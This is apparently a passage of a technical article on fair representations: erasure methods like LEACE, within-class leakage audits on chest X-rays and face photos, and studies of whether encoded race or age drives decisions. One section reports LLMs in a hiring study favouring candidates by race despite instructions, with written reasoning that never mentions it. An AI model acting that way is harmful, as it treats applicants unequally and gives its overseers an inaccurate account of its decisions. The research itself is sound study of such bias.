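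Trying several families of classifiers catches failures that a single probe would miss. The Obliviator researchers test every representation with three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and report the best score. In one experiment with a deeper encoder and no second step, the neural networks scored at chance while a support vector machine reached about 80%. After the researchers compressed the same vectors into fewer dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the original vectors had still contained the attribute in a form that the networks had trouble learning.

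But ten failed attackers, like one, give only a lower bound on how well the protected group can be predicted. The attackers also need to include classifier families that work differently from the method under test. Both nonlinear methods penalise dependence that shows up in smooth similarities between vectors, and the support vector machines in these tests rely on the same kind of similarity. Nearest neighbours was the strongest attacker on two of the three datasets in the table.

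One argument for using a varied set of attackers is that it can include a nearest-neighbour classifier. As the training set grows, this classifier approaches the best possible accuracy on any data, provided the number of neighbours it uses grows at a suitable rate. With unlimited data, its failure to predict the protected group better than chance would therefore show that no classifier could. However, there is no general rule for how much data is enough, and for vectors with hundreds of coordinates the amount could be far larger than any real dataset.

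A direct test of independence doesn't require choosing a classifier, though it can miss weak dependence in small samples. For the October 2026 method, the researchers measured HSIC on held-out tweets, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to estimate the values expected by chance. They ran this test on 20 separate samples of each size, at a significance level where about one sample in 20 would fail by chance even if the representation and race were independent.

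| Erased vectors | Samples of 1,000 | Samples of 2,000 | Samples of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention tweets | 0 of 20 show dependence | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment tweets | 0 of 20 show dependence | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

With 1,000 tweets per sample, the tests would not have detected that the erased vectors depend on race, but with 5,000 the dependence was clear. The original BERT vectors failed every independence test at every sample size. Erasure reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 84 on the mention tweets and 67 on the sentiment tweets, so it removed most of the measured dependence, but we cannot derive a limit on the gap in approval rates from a small HSIC.

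## Attribute information among people with the same outcome

Independence requires the representation Z to have the same overall distribution in each group. Equalized odds instead compares the groups among people with the same outcome Y, such as applicants who would repay a loan. Z can be independent of the protected attribute A across the population and still reveal A among people who share an outcome. A population-wide probe can miss this within-class leakage entirely.

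### A group hidden until the outcome is known

In a small example from He and colleagues, Y and A are independent fair coin flips, and Z is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For a bank, this gives four equally common kinds of applicant.

| Group (A) | Outcome (Y) | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repays (1) | 1 |
| 0 | Defaults (0) | 0 |
| 1 | Repays (1) | 0 |
| 1 | Defaults (0) | 1 |

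Half of each group has Z = 1, so no probe can predict A from Z better than chance. But among applicants who repay, Z is 1 for everyone in group 0 and 0 for everyone in group 1. Z and Y together therefore determine the group.

A bank that approves everyone with Z = 1 approves 50% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. In group 0 it approves every repayer and no defaulters, and in group 1 every defaulter and no repayers, so equalized odds fails as badly as it can. The bank doesn't need to know Y for this to happen, because Y only determines which applicants we compare afterwards. (A bank trying to predict repayment would have no reason to choose this rule, since Z alone says nothing about repayment either.)

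The bound on the gap in approval rates has a counterpart for each outcome. Let BA*(y) be the highest balanced accuracy that any predictor of A from Z can reach among people with Y = y. Then for every classifier the bank could use,

gap in approval rates among people with Y = y ≤ 2 × BA*(y) − 1.

The earlier proof also applies within each outcome class, so every classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds if and only if Z has the same distribution in both groups within each class. Madras and colleagues prove a similar bound on the sum of the two gaps, using an adversary that receives Y as well as Z. Their proof again requires the best possible adversary.

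### What the outcome alone reveals

A population-wide probe can also raise a false alarm, as with the gender probe that scored 80% on an encoder that kept only profession. In lending, suppose Z is a copy of Y and the groups' base rates are 60% and 40%. A probe can reach a balanced accuracy of 60%, but any decision based on this Z treats all repayers the same, whatever their group.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call what Y reveals about an attribute its "fundamental leakage". Anyone entitled to learn Y can infer this much, so no encoder can prevent it. He and colleagues express it as a ceiling on AUC. If p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' base rates, then

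label-only ceiling = ½ + |p₁ − p₀| / 2.

In the lending example, the ceiling on an attacker's AUC is 0.60. If there is no within-class leakage, a person's vector depends on their group only through their outcome. The attacker can then do no better than infer the outcome and guess the group from it, so an AUC above the ceiling in the whole population proves that Z leaks A within at least one class.

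An AUC that does not exceed the ceiling does not rule out a leak among people with the same outcome. In the exclusive-or example, the ceiling and the best population-wide AUC are both 0.5, yet the representation completely reveals the attribute within each outcome class.

Stadler and colleagues also prove that some leakage beyond Y is unavoidable if every input leaves some doubt about its label. If knowing Z makes the best guess of Y 1.5 times as accurate, it also makes the best guess of some attribute at least about 1.5 times as accurate, even for someone who already knows Y. That attribute could be any that can be defined from the data, however contrived, so the theorem does not show that race or gender must leak.

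### Why independence forces a leak within a class

He and colleagues consider one chosen attribute, A, and an outcome, Y, that has two values and whose base rates differ between groups. They prove by contradiction that if a representation is independent of A but still contains information about Y, it must also contain information about A within at least one outcome class.

1. Suppose Z does not leak A within either class. Take any set S of vectors. A share s₁ of repayers and a share s₀ of defaulters have vectors in S, and these shares are the same in both groups.
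2. In a group with base rate p, the share of people whose vectors are in S is p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀.
3. The two groups' shares therefore differ by (p₁ − p₀)(s₁ − s₀).
4. If Z is independent of A, this difference is zero. Since p₁ and p₀ differ, s₁ must equal s₀.
5. This is true for every set S, so repayers and defaulters have the same distribution of vectors and Z cannot help to predict repayment.

The same result applies to a single decision, where demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds. The invented bank in the first section satisfied equalized odds but approved 56% of group 0 and 44% of group 1. Suppose it must now approve 50% of each group.

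| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 44 of 60 (73%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 6 of 40 (15%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

The bank can divide up the changes differently, but as long as its decisions carry some information about repayment, it cannot close both of the lower gaps, even with a better encoder or a stronger adversary.

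With more than two outcomes, the conflict can disappear. Suppose borrowers repay on time, repay late or default, and the groups differ only in the share of repayers who are late. If Z records only whether someone defaults, it is independent of A, carries no information about A within any outcome class, and still helps predict the outcome.

Linear erasure has a similar conflict. After LEACE, any weighted sum of the coordinates has the same average in both groups. If such a score averages d points higher for repayers than for defaulters in each group, then group a's average is its defaulters' average plus pₐ·d, where pₐ is the share of the group who repay. For the overall averages to match, people in group 1 must score (p₁ − p₀)·d points lower on average than people in group 0 with the same outcome, or higher if p₁ is smaller than p₀. SPLINCE, the eraser by Holstege and colleagues that preserves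 the covariance with Y, has the same problem because it also equalises the averages.

### Chest radiographs that passed two audits

He and colleagues tested these ideas on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. In their scenario, a hospital shares vectors instead of images so that others can train classifiers to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The vectors should not reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, because that would disclose past invasive treatment. Y is pneumothorax and A is the presence of a tube. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the label-only ceiling is 0.886.

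RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest radiographs, turned each image into 768 numbers. The researchers fitted LEACE on one set of patients, trained attackers on a second and tested them on a third. They used logistic regression and a neural network as attackers, and reported whichever did better on validation data. Some attackers were given only Z, and others were also given Y. The researchers scored those given Y by within-class AUC, the probability that the attacker ranks a patient with a tube above a patient with the same diagnosis but no tube.

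After LEACE, the vectors could still be used to predict the tube label among people with the same diagnosis. The within-class AUC was 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), whereas chance results rarely exceeded 0.578 when the researchers shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis. Yet the vectors passed two audits that data holders might use. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. The best attack from Z alone reached 0.804, below the label-only ceiling of 0.886, so the vectors seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

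The second audit failed because it mostly compared patients with different diagnoses. In about 80% of the pairs made up of one patient with a tube and one without, the two patients also differ in diagnosis, so the population-wide AUC depends mostly on how well the attacker ranks these pairs. LEACE disrupts much of this ranking, which can lower the overall AUC below the ceiling even when the attacker can still easily tell which patients with the same diagnosis have a tube.

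Population-wide attacks did recover information about the attribute, with an AUC of 0.804, which is far above chance. A developer aiming for demographic parity would have rejected these vectors. They passed only because the first audit was linear and used the fitting data, and the second allowed any attribute information that the diagnosis might explain.

### Who bears the cost of erasure

LEACE also made pneumothorax harder to detect. The AUC of a linear classifier trained for the task fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and pairs of patients who differed in both diagnosis and tube status accounted for 73% of the drop. The table shows how often this classifier ranked a patient with pneumothorax above a patient with neither pneumothorax nor a tube.

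| Patient with pneumothorax | Original vectors | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Has no tube | 0.886 | 0.808 |
| Has a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 |

With the original vectors, the classifier detected pneumothorax more easily in patients who had a tube, probably because it used tubes as a shortcut. After LEACE, it had trouble telling patients with both pneumothorax and a tube from patients with neither. LEACE makes the average vectors of patients with and without tubes equal. Since tubes and pneumothorax usually occur together, this must lower the scores of patients with tubes relative to others with the same diagnosis.

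He and colleagues derive a formula for the size of this effect. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones with probability q within each tube group, then it ranks a sick patient with a tube above a healthy patient without one with probability

Φ((1 − p₁ + p₀) × Φ⁻¹(q)).

With q = 0.808 and the base rates above, the formula gives 0.58, close to the observed 0.614. Its value is somewhat too low because LEACE only approximately equalises the averages on new patients. The AUC of a neural network trained on the same vectors fell by only 0.021, so most of the information about pneumothorax remained in nonlinear form.

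### Erasing within each class

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), a variant proposed by He and colleagues, finds the direction that covaries with A separately among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0, then removes both directions from everyone's whitened vectors. Fitting requires both labels, but the hospital can apply the map to new patients without knowing either. On the fitting data, the groups then have equal average vectors within each outcome class. Their overall averages still differ by the amount that the link between Y and A accounts for.

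| AUC | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting tubes, whole population | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Predicting tubes, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Predicting pneumothorax, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Predicting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the accuracy that the linear classifier lost under LEACE, with almost the same within-class leakage. A population-wide attack would have ranked TC-LEACE as leakier, because it is designed to keep the information about tubes that can be inferred from the diagnosis.

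Neither method prevents a neural network from finding the tubes, and a within-class AUC of 0.767 is far from protection. TC-LEACE should at least have stopped logistic regression, but that attacker did slightly better against it than against LEACE, probably because there was too little data. Only 170 images show a tube without pneumothorax, and about 100 of them were available to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When the researchers instead fitted the erasers on the vectors to be released, logistic regression scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two classes after TC-LEACE, and 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. The neural network still reached 0.655 and 0.740.

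An older approach, post-hoc orthogonalization, made the leak worse. It calculates the average difference between images with and without tubes and subtracts it according to each patient's tube status. Most of that difference reflects pneumothorax, so among patients with the same diagnosis the correction is too large and pushes the two groups apart. A neural network's within-class AUC for predicting tube status rose from 0.877 on the original vectors to 0.944. It also rose with the other two encoders tested, in one case from 0.803 to 0.946.

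### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

A single hospital dataset has only one strength of association between A and Y. To vary that strength, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "blond hair". They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute in each pair as Y and the other as A. Of these pairs, 85 had enough images of every combination. The difference in base rates ranged from 0 to 0.684. They tested each pair with four general-purpose image encoders.

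| Attack on A after LEACE | AUC, range across encoders |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, fitting data | 0.5 |
| Linear attacker, new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network, new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |
| Best attacker within outcome classes, new people | 0.860 to 0.900 |

LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the within-class leakage, measured as AUC above 0.5. The last two rows are nearly identical, however, so for these photographs a neural network attack on the whole population would have exposed the problem without any labels for Y. The population-wide AUC exceeded the within-class AUC by only 0.003 on average, and by 0.008 to 0.010 for the third of pairs with the strongest association. The leakage was missed here mainly because the probes were linear. Testing within classes mattered much more for the radiographs, where A and Y were very closely linked.

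The benefit of TC-LEACE also depended on the strength of the association. He and colleagues had predicted that, across all 85 pairs, it would reduce a linear classifier's loss of accuracy on people who differed in both A and Y. The estimated loss fell from between 0.011 and 0.014 to between 0.004 and 0.007, but after they corrected for twelve tests, the p-values were 0.056 to 0.109, so the hypothesis failed by the standard they had set beforehand. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. In the weakest third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes two directions instead of one. They had also predicted that within-class leakage would be no higher than with LEACE, and it was 0.004 to 0.009 lower.

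### What carries over to fairness

He and colleagues studied privacy. Their attributes include the presence of a chest tube, which does not define a protected group, and facial attributes that are mostly stand-ins for something sensitive, though a few pairs use "male" or "young" as A. The theorem still applies fully to fairness, because it depends only on how often each combination of A, Y and Z occurs.

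The measured leakage implies a minimum for how differently some decision rule could treat the groups. If an attacker's AUC within an outcome class is a, some cutoff on its score flags the two groups at rates that differ by at least 1 − √(2(1 − a)). The within-class AUC of 0.771 is an average over the two diagnoses, so at least one diagnosis has an AUC that high, and for that diagnosis some rule would flag the groups at rates at least 32 percentage points apart. A classifier that only predicts pneumothorax may have a much smaller gap. Still, erasing tube information with LEACE made the linear classifier more likely to miss pneumothorax in patients with tubes. If having a tube were a protected attribute, this would be the kind of harm that equalized odds is meant to rule out.

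Such large effects are less likely with the usual fairness datasets, where A and Y are less closely linked. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) reports that 31% of men and 11% of women in the Adult data have high incomes, and that 40% of white and 53% of Black defendants in COMPAS reoffend. These differences of about 0.20 and 0.13 are similar to those in the top third of the face pairs, where the average was 0.226. In the radiographs the difference was 0.77.

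Auditing within classes also takes more data, because the rarest combination of A and Y limits precision. Each test set of radiographs had 3,174 images with neither a tube nor pneumothorax but only 34 with a tube alone. A 95% interval around a balanced accuracy of 50% would therefore extend more than 8 points on each side.

### Fairness methods that condition on the outcome

Fairness researchers had built the within-class condition into training well before this study. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave an adversary the classifier's prediction and the true label. If the best possible adversary can guess the protected attribute no better from both than from the label alone, the classifier satisfies equalized odds. On Adult, their classifier came within 1% of equalized odds. But the adversary received only that classifier's output,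 so a bank that trained its own classifier on the internal vectors would get no such assurance. Madras and colleagues solved this problem by giving their adversary the whole representation. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) proposed penalising the mutual information between Z and A given Y.

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adversary for each outcome class. They proved that if Z has the same distribution in both groups within each class, the gap in overall approval rates for any classifier on Z is no larger than the gap in base rates. A developer can therefore aim for equalized odds without making overall approval rates more unequal than the outcomes. On Adult, the two adversaries reduced the equalized odds gap more than the single adversary of Madras and colleagues, but Zhao and colleagues had also changed the adversary's loss function.

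For text, *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification* (2022) pursues the same condition without an adversary, by training the encoder on comparisons between examples. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) kept the adversary and gave it the true label. They scored fairness as 100 minus a measure of how much the share of correctly recognised cases differs between groups, and picked the fairest model that gave up at most 5% of accuracy on development data. Adding the label raised the fairness score from 92.9 to 95.2 on tweets and from 62.0 to 63.7 on biographies, and accuracy rose slightly. The fairness gains are smaller than the standard deviations of ordinary adversarial training over five runs (4.1 and 2.2 points), so the evidence for an improvement is modest. The scores describe only the classifier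 trained alongside the encoder, and a new attacker working within each class might recover much more about the protected attribute.

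## Whether an encoded attribute is used in decisions

A representation Z can encode a protected attribute A even when a classifier that takes Z as input does not use that information. A probe tests only whether Z encodes A, not whether the classifier uses the part of Z that encodes A or whether the groups receive unequal outcomes. The classifier uses that part if changing it alone would change some of the classifier's decisions.

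### How the three facts come apart

Suppose a bank receives two numbers for each applicant, a credit score and a marker that is 0 or 1 depending on the applicant's group. The first three rows of the table describe such banks. The last row is the exclusive-or example from the previous section, where Z is a single number that equals 1 for repayers in group 0 and defaulters in group 1.

| Scores above 60 (group 0, group 1) | Bank's rule | Does Z encode the group? | Does the rule use it? | Outcome |
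|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | Approve scores above 60 | Yes | No | Equal approval rates |
| 60%, 40% | Approve scores above 60 | Yes | No | 60% and 40% approved |
| 60%, 40% | Lower group 1's cutoff until 60% pass | Yes | Yes | Equal approval rates |
| No score | Approve Z = 1 | No | No | Equal approval rates, but every repayer in group 0 and none in group 1 approved |

In the second row the bank ignores the marker, but approval rates still differ because the scores themselves differ between groups.

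A person's group can also affect a decision without being readable from the vector. Suppose group 1 scores 10 points lower than group 0 on average, and an encoder that can infer the group from the file adds 10 points to everyone in group 1. The groups' scores may then look identical, but two people from different groups with equally good files get different scores. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that hiding the group may require this kind of unequal treatment inside the encoder.

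### Recognising race from X-rays

The most direct debate about whether encoding implies use has been in medical imaging. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. On chest X-rays from datasets not used in training, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

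The researchers could not explain how the networks did it. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached 0.65. The networks still succeeded after filtering had left images that the radiologists on the team could not identify as X-rays. (The result may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound videos, apparently by recognising known confounders.)

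Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can learn to recognise race. They also concluded that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes", but their experiments did not test that claim. Their evidence of unequal performance came from earlier studies.

In a 2021 version of the study, the team also probed networks trained to detect disease. They replaced the last layer of such a network and trained only the new layer to predict race. The new layer succeeded, which suggested to them that disease networks were likely to use race in their decisions. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) repeated this test on 127,118 chest X-rays and added controls. The table shows how well the new layer identified each racial group.

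| What the fixed network had learned | White (AUC) | Asian (AUC) | Black (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Recognising everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network had never processed an X-ray, so it cannot have learned to diagnose disease by race, yet a probe could recover race from its features just as well. Features that describe images well in general can be used for many tasks, and the original last layer may give no weight to the combinations that reveal race. Disease networks may still use race, but the controls show that this probe cannot establish whether they do.

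Glocker and colleagues therefore tried three other tests.

- They resampled the test set so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. On this dataset, differences in how often the network wrongly reported "no finding" disappeared. Differences in detecting pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, remained, and detection was worse for Black patients.
- They trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. Disease detection hardly changed (for pleural effusion, the AUC was 0.86 instead of 0.87), which suggests that information about race adds little to it.
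- They plotted the main directions in which the vectors varied. In the network trained on all three tasks, disease was clearest along the second direction and race along the third and fourth.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease networks used race, but warned that their plots could miss weak relationships. Some statistical tests did find differences between racial groups in the disease scores. None of the three tests changed what a trained network encoded about race while leaving the rest of its encoding unchanged, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether the networks used race.

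### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

A more direct approach is to train many networks that encode the attribute to different degrees, and see whether their fairness changes too. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) did this with age and pleural effusion. Each network had a second output that predicted age. Depending on a multiplier, training either rewarded the encoder for keeping information about age or, as in gradient reversal, penalised it. The researchers used 25 multipliers with five runs each, and repeated the experiment on training data with different links between age and disease.

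| Training data | Difference in average age, patients with and without effusion | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | Removed | 0.12 (not significant) |

The correlation was negative, so networks that encoded age less well tended to be fairer. It was strong only when age helped predict the diagnosis in the training data.

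Some of the networks encoded age equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe would have given them similar scores. Yet performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age in those trained on balanced data, compared with about 47% per decade in those trained on biased data.

Brown and colleagues also found a significant correlation (0.47) between how well networks encoded race and how unfairly they detected enlarged hearts, so encoding sometimes matters. A skin classifier was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but they concluded that its use of age was not the cause, because varying how well it encoded age had no significant effect. That conclusion is less secure, because the correlation was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that they counted as evidence of use in the original X-ray data.

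### Removing the attribute from a finished representation

Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests an existing classifier. The researcher removes the attribute from the vectors by null-space projection, gives the changed vectors to the same classifier and measures how much its accuracy drops. A large drop is supposed to show that the classifier was using the attribute.

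Kumar and colleagues object that the drop may instead occur because null-space projection damages features correlated with the attribute, which also lowers the accuracy of classifiers that ignore the attribute. Removing the same number of random directions controls for the general loss of dimensions, but not for the damage to those particular features. If accuracy doesn't drop, the classifier may still be using nonlinear information about the attribute that the projection left behind.

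Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to 230,697 X-rays in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They used six existing encoders and 24 patient attributes. For each attribute in turn, they subtracted from each vector the part that a linear model could predict from that attribute, then trained a new linear classifier for each of ten findings, such as pneumonia.

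| Attribute | Probe's AUC for the attribute | Average drop in AUC for the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to recover made almost no difference to the findings. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding in the patient records mattered much more, explaining about half of the variation in the size of the drop.

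Performance gaps between racial groups also did not correspond to the use of race. Across nine encoders, the average difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups was 0.069. Removing race linearly barely changed this gap (from 0.071 to 0.070 for the six main encoders), and removing two heart conditions correlated with race widened it to 0.079. Part of the gap is probably noise, since the difference between the best and worst of four groups is never negative. Averaged over findings, the groups' AUCs were all between 0.752 and 0.767.

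Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so their test measures whether the attribute adds linear information that other features cannot replace. A classifier might rely heavily on race when it is available and still do nearly as well without it after retraining. Testing whether a particular classifier uses race requires keeping that classifier fixed.

### Changing the attribute in the input

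An auditor can test whether decisions depend on an attribute by changing the input, without identifying which part of the vector encodes the attribute. For example, the auditor can send an employer pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name, with one name more common among Black people and the other more common among white people. If the decisions differ systematically, the names caused the difference.

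The test works less well when the attribute affects much of the input. Even a résumé test doesn't isolate race perfectly, because a name may also suggest social class. The problem is harder for X-rays. Petersen and colleagues note that a patient's sex can affect an image through many causal paths, and that it is unclear which of these to change to create the "same" X-ray of a person of the other sex. For example, sex affects body shape, but it may also affect which diseases a person develops.

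### Interventions inside language models

Researchers can change a language model's input, observe its decisions and then intervene on its internal vectors without retraining it. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in a study of hiring, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés for information technology jobs, varied the candidates' names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

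In a simple version of the task, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models tested. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The candidates' names gave the same information about race in both versions, so the added context probably changed how the models used race, not whether they could recognise it.

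The models' written explanations did not reveal the effect of the demographic signal. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés changed with that signal, but race and gender never appeared in the model's reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then intervened on the open models. At each layer they compared the average internal vectors for texts about Black and white people, and did the same for men and women. These texts came from a separate synthetic dataset. If u is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the intervention replaces each internal vector v with

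v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

This gives every vector the same neutral value along u. The researchers applied it to every word in every layer, for race and gender together. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5.

The intervention also worked when the résumés mentioned a college instead of giving names. Models had favoured candidates affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. A college signals more than race, but the intervention removed most of this gap using directions derived from a different dataset, which suggests that the models had used race.

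As with amnesic probing, the intervention might have reduced the gap by damaging the models, but the side effects were mostly small. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 for the fourth. In settings where the models had been unbiased, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. The results are good evidence that these models' decisions depended on the directions the researchers changed. The researchers were not trying to make race unrecoverable, and the results do not show that it was.

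Such interventions do not always transfer well. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan (2025) roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models, but their method generalised poorly to differently worded prompts.

### Does more leakage go with more unequal outcomes?

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared leakage with the outcome gap between groups across eight training methods. One dataset was tweets, where the task was to classify sentiment and the protected attribute was race, inferred from dialect. The other was online biographies, where the task was to predict profession and the attribute was gender. They measured leakage by how accurately a neural attacker could predict the protected attribute. The outcome gap was the root-mean-square difference between groups in how often the classifier recognised members of a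 class. The table shows five of the methods.

| Method | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: outcome gap | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 points | 98.0% | 14.9 points |
| Null-space projection | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Classifier given the group | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
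| Contrastive training | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |

The method in the fourth row adds the person's group to the representation and trains on rebalanced data. It leaked the group completely but was among the fairest methods. Contrastive training, which mixes the groups' vectors, leaked the least, but its outcome gap on the biographies was slightly larger than ordinary training's.

Shen and colleagues report correlations of 0.072 on tweets and −0.222 on biographies between fairness measured by leakage and fairness measured by outcomes. These figures are less precise than they look because the researchers ran each method five times and then simulated thousands of points from the results. The correlations therefore mostly reflect differences between a handful of methods. But one method with total leakage and small outcome gaps is enough to disprove the general claim that fair outcomes require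 low leakage.

Research on word embeddings suggests the same, though it measures stereotyped associations rather than how well a classifier can recover a person's group. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether, for example, male words lie closer than female words to words about careers. They made embeddings more or less biased by this measure, then trained hundreds of models on them to detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. They found no correlation between the embeddings' bias and the models' bias that held across tasks and languages.

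Later studies suggest that the correlation between internal and outcome measures depends on how closely the two measurements match. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the tasks themselves and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation from earlier work vanished (r² = 0.025) when the internal measure came from a different dataset than the task. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 language models and found that internal and outcome measures did not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for such mismatches.

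The main conflicting evidence comes from medical imaging. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained networks on chest X-rays and measured the correlation between how well a probe could recover an attribute and how much the rate of missed diagnoses differed between groups. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 across the five combinations of attribute and task they report. Judging from the p-values, each correlation is based on only about 24 to 34 networks, but correlations this strong are unlikely to be due to chance.

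The two results are probably compatible. Shen and colleagues compared methods with different aims, one of which deliberately supplied the group. Yang and colleagues varied the training settings. When age predicts disease in the training data, networks that learn more about age may well also use it more. Brown and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since stronger encoding went with more unfairness when age predicted the diagnosis but not when the data were balanced. Yang and colleagues also say that encoding an attribute does not necessarily make a model unfair.

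### Unused information can be used later

A classifier's decisions are better evidence than leakage. A company that keeps its vectors private can measure the decisions of its own classifier, but a credit bureau cannot measure those of classifiers that its customers have not built yet.

Suppose the first bank to buy the vectors trains a classifier that gives the group marker no weight, because the marker doesn't help predict repayment. A second bank trains its classifier to predict past decisions by loan officers who discriminated. The marker helps predict those decisions, so ordinary training gives it weight, even though the vectors are the same. This can happen without the second bank intending to discriminate or even knowing that the marker exists.

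A test of whether a classifier uses an attribute covers only the classifiers and tasks in that test. Kim and colleagues removed the linearly encoded information about sex and race from the vectors, with almost no effect on the findings, but a neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear classifier, or one fine-tuned for a new purpose, could use this information.

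The choice of method can depend on who will receive the vectors. In Shen and colleagues' experiment on tweets, giving the model each author's group led to a smaller outcome gap than contrastive training did, so a developer who will keep the vectors private may prefer that method. But anyone who received the vectors could identify every author's group.

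## Why independence from the attribute is not the same as fairness

Suppose a developer has proved that the representation Z is exactly independent of the protected attribute A. No classifier can recover A from Z, and any bank that bases its decisions only on Z approves both groups at the same rate. The fairness of those decisions still depends on whether equal approval rates are the right goal and on how the encoder made the rates equal.

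### Unequal base rates force errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that demographic parity has a price when the base rates p₀ and p₁ differ. If a classifier approves both groups at the same rate, its error rates e₀ and e₁ satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

The proof takes three steps.

1. A group's approval rate can differ from its base rate only if the classifier makes mistakes. If 60 of 100 applicants would repay and the bank approves 45, at least 15 decisions are wrong. So if r is the approval rate, |r − pₐ| ≤ eₐ in each group a.
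2. Under demographic parity, r is the same in both groups.
3. The distance from p₀ to p₁ is at most the distance from p₀ to r plus the distance from r to p₁, so it is at most e₀ + e₁.

If the two groups have base rates of 60% and 30%, their error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. More data or a better encoder cannot change this. The table shows the smallest possible errors for a bank that knows exactly who would repay.

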